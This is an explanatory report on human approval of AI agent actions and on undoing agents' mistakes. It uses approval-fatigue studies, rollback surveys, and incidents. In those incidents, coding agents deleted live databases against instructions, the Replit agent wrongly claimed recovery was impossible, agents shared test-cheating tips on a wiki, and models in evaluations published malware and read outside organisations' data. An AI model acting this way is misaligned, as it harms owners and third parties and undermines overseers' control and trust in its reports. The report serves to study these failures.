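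ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports that only 36% of more than 3,400 respondents in IT audit, security, privacy and similar fields said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. Another 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, which can prevent later mistakes but cannot undo an e-mail that has already been sent. A further 11% said that people step in only when something alerts them, and 20% did not know.

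People are also less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot. In Anthropic's February data, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of the calls on the most complex ones. This is partly because a person can't easily approve every step of a task that has hundreds.

The main objection to asking for approval is that people click "approve" out of habit. Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files, unless they had chosen other settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

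A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. To tell whether users are approving requests carefully or out of habit, researchers need to know which requests should have been refused.

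Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. It paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

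Fatigue within a session explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but most testers also missed the command when they were fresh. They may already have been in the habit of approving commands without checking them, or they may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs and nothing was at stake. Developers working on their own systems might do better. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a request to charge a customer $60 looks normal unless the reviewer remembers that the price is $50.

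The study also served a commercial purpose, since Anthropic was announcing that an automated check, called auto mode, would replace most permission requests for many subscribers. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. The gap is too large for the choice of testers to fully explain, but no outside group has confirmed it, and the check might have done worse on the testers' own projects.

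If a reviewer caught 13.6% of the 10,000-call fleet's irreversible mistakes, about 250 of the 292 a year would still go through. This is only an illustration, because the 13.6% rate comes from dangerous commands and is applied here to mistakes of every kind.

### How users change their settings

Many users have stopped reviewing individual actions. According to the August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. Rewinding Claude Code doesn't undo shell commands, so these users are skipping approval for commands they can't rewind.

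In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. It argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which would slow people down without necessarily improving safety.

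That argument is convincing for file edits, because a developer can inspect and revert them before releasing the software. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise for this reason. Interrupting an agent after it has e-mailed a customer prevents only later e-mails, so watching and intervening can't replace prior approval when an action can't be undone.

Approving only the irreversible calls would take much less time. At five seconds each, one person would need almost 14 hours to approve all 10,000 calls but under seven minutes for the 80 irreversible ones. Even at a minute each, the 80 would take 80 minutes. This works only if the software can tell which calls are irreversible. Also, 80 requests in one sitting is more than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. A company could split the requests between several people or ask for one decision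 on a whole batch, such as approving the price once before the billing agent sends 400 receipts.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model rated the harm, on a scale from 0 to 10, in sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, scored 0, and deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because they cover only flagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

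### Whether companies can undo what their agents do

Surveys of companies differ widely on how many can undo agents' actions, and two of the conflicting answers are connected with Rubrik. The company sells data backup and recovery, including a product for undoing agents' mistakes. Its research unit, Rubrik Zero Labs, surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders for *The State of the Agent* (2026). It found that 88% wanted an "undo" button for specific agent actions that would not require resetting the whole system, and that none had one. Rubrik's press release on the same research gives 88% as the share who "lack the ability" to roll back agent actions without disrupting their systems. That implies 12% may have the ability, which contradicts the report.

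Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) announced a study, supported by Rubrik, that surveyed 804 senior decision-makers in nine countries. Their companies all used AI agents and had annual revenue of at least 500 million dollars. Of those surveyed, 30% had "robust, fully tested" rollback for harmful agent actions, while 43% said their recovery processes did not cover all agents or types of incident.

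Some of the gap between none and 30% probably comes from differences in the questions and respondents. An "undo" button for single actions is a stricter requirement than tested rollback, and a vice-president may be more optimistic about recovery than the people who carry it out. The figures also don't show whether a company can only restore its own database or can also recover money that has reached someone else's bank. A company could truthfully report tested rollback and still be unable to recall a single receipt. Both results help sell Rubrik's product, so they are weak evidence of how common the capability is, but they do suggest that many managers worry about lacking it.

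Sinch, a company that sells business messaging, surveyed more than 2,500 senior decision-makers and found that three-quarters of enterprises had "rolled back or shut down" an agent that dealt with customers, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. The figure does not cover whether the companies reversed anything the agent had done. Nearly a third gave exposed customer data as the leading reason, and withdrawing the agent doesn't remove that data from whoever received it. The share that had withdrawn an agent was higher, at 81%, among companies with mature rules for governing AI, perhaps because they notice more problems.

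Stopping an agent quickly at least limits how much there is to correct. In the ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how fast they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected it to take longer. The billing agent sent about 133 wrong receipts an hour, so taking an hour to stop it after noticing the error would leave about 133 more customers to write to.

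### How much research deals with rollback

Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in 27 of the 435 works they surveyed (6%), and call it "the rarest capability". They divide the handling of an agent's stored information into ten stages, including observing it, writing it down, retrieving it, acting on it, auditing it and rolling it back. Most of the works concentrate on collecting and retrieving information.

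The survey's selection of works probably affects the share. It drew on a search of four collections of research papers, mainly from 2023 to 2026, and included studies of how agents keep and use lasting state, along with benchmarks, typical failures and some older foundational work. It excluded agent applications that only add an existing memory system. A paper on reversing a payment might therefore not qualify if its agent remembers nothing between tasks, while a paper on correcting a stored preference would.

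## Incidents in which agents deleted live data

AI coding agents deleted two companies' live databases, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both companies got their data back, although those trying to recover it had reason to believe that no recent copy was left. Restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have brought back the deleted records, so the data had to come from copies of the databases. The owners and the hosting company published fairly detailed accounts of the recoveries.

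### Replit and Jason Lemkin, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service where users describe the software they want and an AI agent builds it. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze", so the agent was not supposed to change anything. The project's instruction file also required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a German news report from heise online.

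The agent ran a database command, "npm run db:push", without asking. Commands with this name usually change a database's structure to match the program's code. Lemkin lost the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The command could reach live data because Replit then used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app.

Lemkin reported the deletion on X on 18 July. When he asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data himself. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on 19 July, as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

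The press accounts agree that the agent was wrong but differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while heise online reports that a backup was available and could be imported. Lemkin's own description is the most direct, and it fits the documentation at the time. According to Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, a rollback returned the whole development environment to an earlier checkpoint, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". Neon, a database company whose technology Replit uses for this feature, explains that each checkpoint captures both code and data.

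SaaStr suggests, plausibly, that the agent answered wrongly because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the answer.

According to heise online, he got the data back but lost about 100 hours of work. The site also reports that he described the software as a demo app and that Replit was going to compensate him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

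With the separation, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default, according to Replit. A developer can choose to include the development database but has to restore the live one separately. Replit's *Data recovery* says that users on the Core plan can restore the live database to any moment in the past 7 days, and those on the Pro and Teams plans to any moment in the past 28. It also warns that restoring the database does not restore the app's code, or vice versa.

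An agent working on the development copy should therefore no longer be able to delete live data by accident. But if something else damages the live database, the steps that worked for Lemkin would now restore only the code and conversation, and the user would have to restore the database separately.

### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the company was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

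The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before using them on live data. When it found login details that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

Railway accepts such a request only with an access token, a long password for programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

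The backups also seemed to be gone. Railway's documentation at the time warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the most recent backup Crane could still use was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

### How PocketOS rebuilt its bookings

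On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. PocketOS had restored the old backup, so the rental companies could use the software again, but every reservation and new account from the past three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries, and confirmation e-mails.

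In an invented example, a customer booked a small car in March and paid 240 dollars by card. Stripe has the name, amount and date, the calendar has the pick-up time, and the confirmation e-mail mentions the type of car. Together, these are enough to hand over the keys. But if another customer booked by telephone and planned to pay at the counter, the booking may not appear in any of the three.

The old backup also had no accounts for customers who had joined PocketOS in the previous 90 days, though Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected to need weeks to fix the mismatch. The invented billing company would have had a similar problem if it had loaded its whole 09:00 backup.

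### Which reports of the recovery are right

Tom's Hardware's early article, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, reported that months of customer data had been wiped out. Later articles reported that Railway had recovered the data. The accounts differ because they describe different days. On Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

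The evidence for the recovery is good because both sides of the dispute confirm it. Crane had criticised Railway harshly and consulted lawyers, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate what the company did for him. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full", and Railway also says the customer has all of it back.

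Crane and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes, but Cooper counts from when he connected with Crane. The recovery ended about two days after the deletion. Crane's first post quotes an earlier public reply from Cooper, Railway's chief executive, so Cooper apparently knew of the problem well before those 30 minutes began.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation of why data could still be recovered. Railway keeps the backups that customers schedule, and it also keeps its own "disaster backups" in another location in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has scheduled any. The agent's request had also marked the customer's backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable on Railway's website. Abdelwahab does not specify which of the two sets Railway used, and PC Gamer describes the one used only as a more recent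 backup.

By Sunday, PocketOS must have had two sets of records to combine, because the recovered database only went up to Friday and customers had been rebuilding and adding bookings since then. The invented billing company had to do the same for the three customers who had signed up again before their old records were restored.

### A person who made the same request

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a live database to the same command, with no agent involved. In the Railway support forum post *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes two conflicting volumes that prevented the database from starting. He decided to delete one and picked the wrong one. He asked Railway whether it had any copy from before 20:40 UTC on 13 April, even a raw snapshot of the disk.

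A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to restore it through a link sent by e-mail. This protection did not cover deletions requested by a program, and the employee pointed out that this was in the documentation for programmers.

Railway's disaster backups are supposed to cover every customer, so it is unclear why Railway could restore PocketOS's data from them but not antjanlaban's. The support employee may not have known that staff could use the backups this way, or Railway may have had no usable copy of his volume. Publicity may also have mattered, since Crane's post reached more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib. Railway recovered PocketOS's data as an exception to its rules at the time.

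### What Railway changed

Railway had already written a function that could delete a volume either immediately or after a delay, which Abdelwahab describes in an earlier engineering post. In the week after the PocketOS incident, the company extended the delay to requests from programs. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), all such deletions now wait 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups.

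With this rule in place, Crane could probably have cancelled the deletion within minutes, because he noticed it almost immediately. But if an agent deletes a volume at 16:00 on a Friday, the 48 hours end at 16:00 on Sunday, and an employee who next reads e-mail on Monday morning is too late to cancel.

The delay has also confused at least one customer. In the support forum post *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that deletions had no effect. Each request returned a success message, but the volume stayed on the list, so he repeated the requests. Railway had queued the volume for removal, and he suggested that the message mention the waiting period. An agent that checks its own work would also see a success message and a volume that was still listed.

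Crane had instead asked Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. A confirmation would stop a deletion before it happens, whereas a delay leaves the service offline until somebody cancels the deletion. But a delay still helps when the owner confirms a deletion by mistake, as antjanlaban probably would have.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane claims that every Railway token gives full control of everything, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that cover a single workspace, project, or environment within a project. He concedes that the website did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped the agent from accessing live data. But these tokens do not restrict the type of action, so none of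 them would have allowed changes to web domains while forbidding deletions. Railway does let customers grant more specific permissions to outside apps, and has promised to reconsider how customers choose a token.

The delay covers only the deletion of whole volumes. If an agent connects to a database and deletes the rows inside it, the volume still exists and nothing waits for 48 hours. In that case the customer needs a backup. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can schedule three kinds:

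- a daily backup, which Railway keeps for 6 days;
- a weekly backup, which it keeps for 27 days;
- a monthly backup, which it keeps for 89 days.

Suppose an agent corrupts some prices and nobody notices for ten days. All the daily backups contain the wrong prices. The newest clean copy is a weekly one made up to seven days before the mistake, so restoring it could erase up to 17 days of other changes.

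For live databases, Railway now recommends adding two things to these backups, a feature that restores the database to a chosen moment and a regular export that the customer stores and controls. The export is the easiest to test, and it would have protected PocketOS even if Railway had been unable to help.

### What brought the data back

The table compares the two main cases with antjanlaban's and with a shorter report from the same forum. In that report, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo describes asking an AI agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database service and its disk, which held about 400 megabytes of backups of a live database, and set up an empty replacement.

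| Case | The task | What disappeared | What brought it back, and who did it | Time | What remained lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin, Replit | Building an app, with changes frozen | Records of over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | A rollback that included the database; Lemkin | About a day | About 100 hours of work |
| PocketOS, Railway | A routine task in the test environment | The live database and, apparently, its backups | At first an old backup and outside records, by PocketOS and its customers; then a recent backup, by Railway | About two days | A weekend of disruption and manual work |
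| antjanlaban, Railway (no agent) | Repairing a database that would not start | The live database | Nothing, according to Railway's reply | – | The deleted data, as far as the thread shows |
| johanstivenrengifo, Railway | Analysing a connection error | About 400 megabytes of backups | Unknown; the customer marked the thread as solved | Unknown | Unknown |

The PocketOS incident is the clearest evidence that a copy has to be outside the agent's reach. Crane's backups belonged to the volume, so the request that deleted the volume also removed them from his list. The data he could use over the weekend was stored elsewhere. Stripe's records survived because neither the agent nor PocketOS could delete them. Mistakes are usually harder to undo when an operator can't rewrite a payment company's records, but here that restriction preserved data Crane could use.

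The token gave access to everything in the Railway account, so an agent that guessed wrongly about one volume could also have deleted a second copy stored elsewhere in the account. A safe copy needs separate login details, which should not be in a file the agent can read.

Lemkin's case is less clear-cut because the rollback he used rewound everything, including the agent's conversation. But only restoring the database brought back the records. Rewinding the conversation would at most have made the agent forget that it had deleted them. It is also unclear whether the agent could have destroyed the database's history. It claimed to have destroyed every version but evidently had not, perhaps because it couldn't or because it never tried.

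A separate backup is not enough if it is old or if nobody will restore it. PocketOS would have lost three months of bookings if it had had only its own backup and no outside records. antjanlaban's provider keeps disaster backups as a matter of policy, but he was still told that his data was gone for good. A company that relies on its provider's backups should find out beforehand whether it can request them and how long a restore would take. Crane wanted hosting companies to publish commitments on these points.

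### Why such reports are poor evidence of frequency

The public learns about cases like these when someone posts about them and the post spreads. Companies have little reason to report a deletion if they can restore last night's backup in ten minutes, and they may prefer to keep quiet if the data is gone for good. Crane lists several earlier incidents with Cursor, including a user who lost a dissertation, and Vanlightly, writing about Replit, mentions that Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted another user's files a few days later. These mistakes therefore happen with more than one product. Estimating how often they happen would also require knowing how many times agents worked on live systems without deleting anything, and deletions are not listed separately in Anthropic's usage data.

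Incident collections can be wrong about the outcome of even a well-known case. The OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", although it is dated 27 April, the day after Crane announced the recovery. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that its incident monitor does not represent its official views. Anyone using such entries to count permanent losses would probably include PocketOS.

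### Whether to believe the agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken the rules in its instructions. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as evidence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them come from the agent.

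Railway confirms the agent's account of the request and the token, and Crane reports that the rules the agent quoted match those in his project and in Cursor's documentation, but nobody can check the guess in the same way. A language model asked why it did something writes an answer that fits the conversation so far, and this conversation contained both the deletion and the rules against it. The answer may be correct, but the model could have written much the same text if something else had led to the deletion. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked".

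Both agents were also wrong about the damage. The Replit agent claimed it had destroyed all versions of the database, but Lemkin restored it within about a day. The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had first tried Replit only about a week earlier. Cursor's agent described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway reversed the deletion two days later. In both cases, recovery depended on copies the agent did not know about.

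An owner in Lemkin's or Crane's position should therefore ask the provider whether the data can be recovered, and leave the damaged system alone until the provider answers. Crane contacted Railway at once, but he had to ask in public and wait two days. Railway's forum reply to antjanlaban had come sooner, but it was more discouraging than the company's backup policy would suggest.

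## Incidents in which agents' actions reached third parties

Lemkin and Crane chose to work with the agents that deleted their data, but the people in the following cases were affected by agents they hadn't chosen to use. Somebody else's agent e-mailed them, or reached a website they moderated or a server where they kept data, and they couldn't switch it off. The organisations running the agents could, but by the time they did, the agents had already affected people and systems outside the organisations' control.

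### Unwanted e-mails and orders

The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, an experiment in which several agents share a group chat and work on open-ended goals for hours a day. The programmer Simon Willison found that their goal on Christmas Day 2025 was "Do random acts of kindness". According to AI Village's summary, quoted by the news site It's FOSS, the agents took this to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Two recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. A third, Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, responded in public with an obscenity.

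Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI* reports that AI Village then changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited e-mails, and admitted that it had not "grappled with" the problem until then. The new prompt could only affect later messages. Gizmodo reports that Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the project.

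The billing company in the invented case could at least correct its receipts, because customers want to know what they actually owe. AI Village had no wrong information to correct. The recipients objected to getting the e-mail at all, so apologizing would have meant sending each of them another unsolicited message.

Mistaken orders create more work for the recipient than a thank-you note does. In May, Willison (2026) criticised another experiment, in which an agent orders goods from suppliers. When it makes a mistake, it often sends the supplier several e-mails with the subject "EMERGENCY". These e-mails are compensations, but they can only request that the order be cancelled or changed. The supplier has to work out which message is the latest, and may already have packed the goods. Willison considers it unethical to take up people's time like this, and wants a person to approve any outgoing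 action that affects others.

### A blog post about a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an account that appeared to belong to an agent sent the project a pull request, which is a proposed code change. According to Willison (2026), the change offered a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request without accepting it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post that named him and accused him of "gatekeeping".

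In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the hit piece an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. At first he did not know who ran the agent, so he had no operator to ask for a retraction. He published his own account instead, followed by three more posts, including "The Operator Came Forward". A public reply reaches some of the people who saw the accusation, but it also tells new readers about it.

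Other people soon published work based on the agent's post. According to 404 Media, Ars Technica ran an article about the affair and then withdrew it because it contained quotations that an AI had made up. Deleting the agent's post would not have removed the article, which Ars Technica had to withdraw itself.

It is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. 404 Media calls it an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had posed as agents on another site. Whoever wrote the post, it would have stayed on the website after the agent was switched off, and deleting it would not have undone its effect on people who had already read it.

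### A result that others had already used

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of an internal model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model found a better way of lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model being trained. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it also opened a pull request on the contest's public GitHub page. The pull request did no obvious harm, but its spread is unusually easy to trace.

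OpenAI quickly closed the request, but several participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record entries cite it, going from 3,030 steps down to 2,890. An agent submitted one of the six. Prime Intellect was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, and the model found the request, built on the method and credited it.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it further, added software that monitors whole sessions, and restored limited access. OpenAI reported no serious repeat in the several weeks since, but the pause and the new safeguards had no effect on the six entries. OpenAI could have withdrawn the method only if every participant had given up a record and forgotten how they set it.

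This trail is visible because contest participants customarily say whose ideas they use. If an agent had posted a company's price list or a customer's address, the people who copied it would have had no reason to say so.

### Clearing up while the agents were still writing

Wiki edits are easy to undo in principle, since a moderator can delete the pages, but agents can make them in bulk. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming, as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was running on them. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by agents.

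The agents began posting links there on 24 May 2026, according to Willison's summary of the researchers' report. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. For several days the agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100 (Business Today, 2026), so the backlog grew by about 300 pages a day.

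The edits stopped on 22 June, but the clean-up took another five weeks. Almost everything the agents had done to the wiki was reversible, and the moderator had the authority to reverse it, but this took tens of hours of deleting pages one by one, usually in the evenings. The work fell to the moderator, who had gained nothing from the tests.

A clean-up like this can only finish once the agents stop, and the moderator could not stop them. The researchers noticed that the edits ended abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it had learned of the edits.

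Copies also survive outside the wiki. Willison has turned the researchers' data into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can download. These copies are useful as evidence, but the moderator cannot delete them.

### A package that was online for an hour

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company tested its models' hacking skills on machines it wrongly believed had no internet connection. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had downloaded and run it.

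In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it believed all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the number overstates the damage, since these systems exist to run suspicious code. The model still obtained one system's login details and used them to open that company's live database. Removing the package from PyPI did not revoke the login details or undo the access to the database.

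In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise. It downloaded the e-mail addresses of all the company's users (433 by its count), read some of their chat histories and deleted one user account. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious of the three incidents.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model put a remote-control script on another organisation's system. It later recognised that the organisation was real and stopped. Of the three models, this one came closest to behaving as Anthropic would want, but stopping does not remove the script, which someone has to know about, find and delete.

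Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the problem. The halt ruled out further incidents of this kind while it lasted, but some organisations had already been affected. Anthropic could at first reach only two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

### Why nobody can make information unread

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending opened files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, some of them not public. OpenAI told the government that the agent had also read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company reviewed the incident and found no sign that the agent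 had seen patient records or deleted anything. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

A rollback could deal only with the test file. The agent had read the rest of the site without changing it, so a backup from the previous day would have restored nothing else. But OpenAI now held copies of what the agent had read, in its record of the agent's work and perhaps in the agent's answer. Waghmare and Sufi's third requirement, that no outsider has seen the changed state, applies again here, except that the outsider saw a state that had not changed.

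OpenAI can delete its own copies, but the government would have to trust that it had done so, and any employee who had read the files would still know their contents. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of what the agent did. Anthropic, for example, needs its transcripts because it has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate its four incidents independently.

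An owner's remaining options depend on the kind of information, and the incident with the 433 users involved several kinds.

| What the model did | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a user account | Restore it from a backup, if there is one | The time the user spent without an account |
| Copied login details for the company's systems | Replace them, so that the copies no longer work | Whatever the model opened with them beforehand |
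| Copied users' e-mail addresses | Warn the users about unwanted or fraudulent messages | The copies, which stay accurate for as long as people keep their addresses |
| Read users' chat histories | Tell the users | What they wrote, now known outside the company |

Deletion, which did the most damage in the Replit and PocketOS cases, is the easiest of the four to repair. Exposed login details come next, because the company can cancel them. It can't do the same for an exposed address or private conversation, so it can only tell the affected users.

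### What notification can do

Telling people that somebody has read their information lets them limit the consequences, for example by replacing a password, closing the security gap or preparing for fraud, but it doesn't reverse the reading. They can't take these steps until they are told, so a delay in telling them adds to the harm.

People notice e-mails and wiki edits, but reading data leaves no sign that its owner would come across in daily work. In these cases, the owners learned of it from the company whose model had done it. The table shows how long that took.

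| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the operator knew | When those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics site | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July for two organisations, later for the third |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By September |
| DseWiki | 24 May to 22 June | OpenAI did not say | The moderator saw the edits on 2 June; OpenAI confirmed its part in September, after a Reuters report |

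The Medicare dates come from e-mails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets these out in order. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. Throughout those 83 days, the weakness that the agent had used remained open to anyone else who found it.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Part of the later delay occurred within the government. OpenAI's message arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office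 heard nine days after the e-mail, and the public learned of the incident on 24 September.

The response was far larger than the intrusion. The government set up a taskforce and started a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency. It also checked the agent's visits to three other public websites. Marles called these visits entirely normal, but according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The minister responsible asked for the Medicare statistics to be moved to a better-protected site. Much of this effort went into establishing that little had happened, which the government could not have known at the start.

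Operators can only report the incidents they find. OpenAI found the Medicare incident while searching billions of past runs, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The same attack led Anthropic to examine 141,006 test runs, but it missed its fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had changed the settings of an outside organisation's system and read one person's private details. After finding that incident in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The affected organisation received Anthropic's notice at least six months after the model changed the settings.

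The law may shorten some of these delays, though according to Nolan, no US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when. Because these reports go to a regulator, the moderator who had spent those evenings deleting pages still depended on researchers, the press or OpenAI to learn whose agents had written them.
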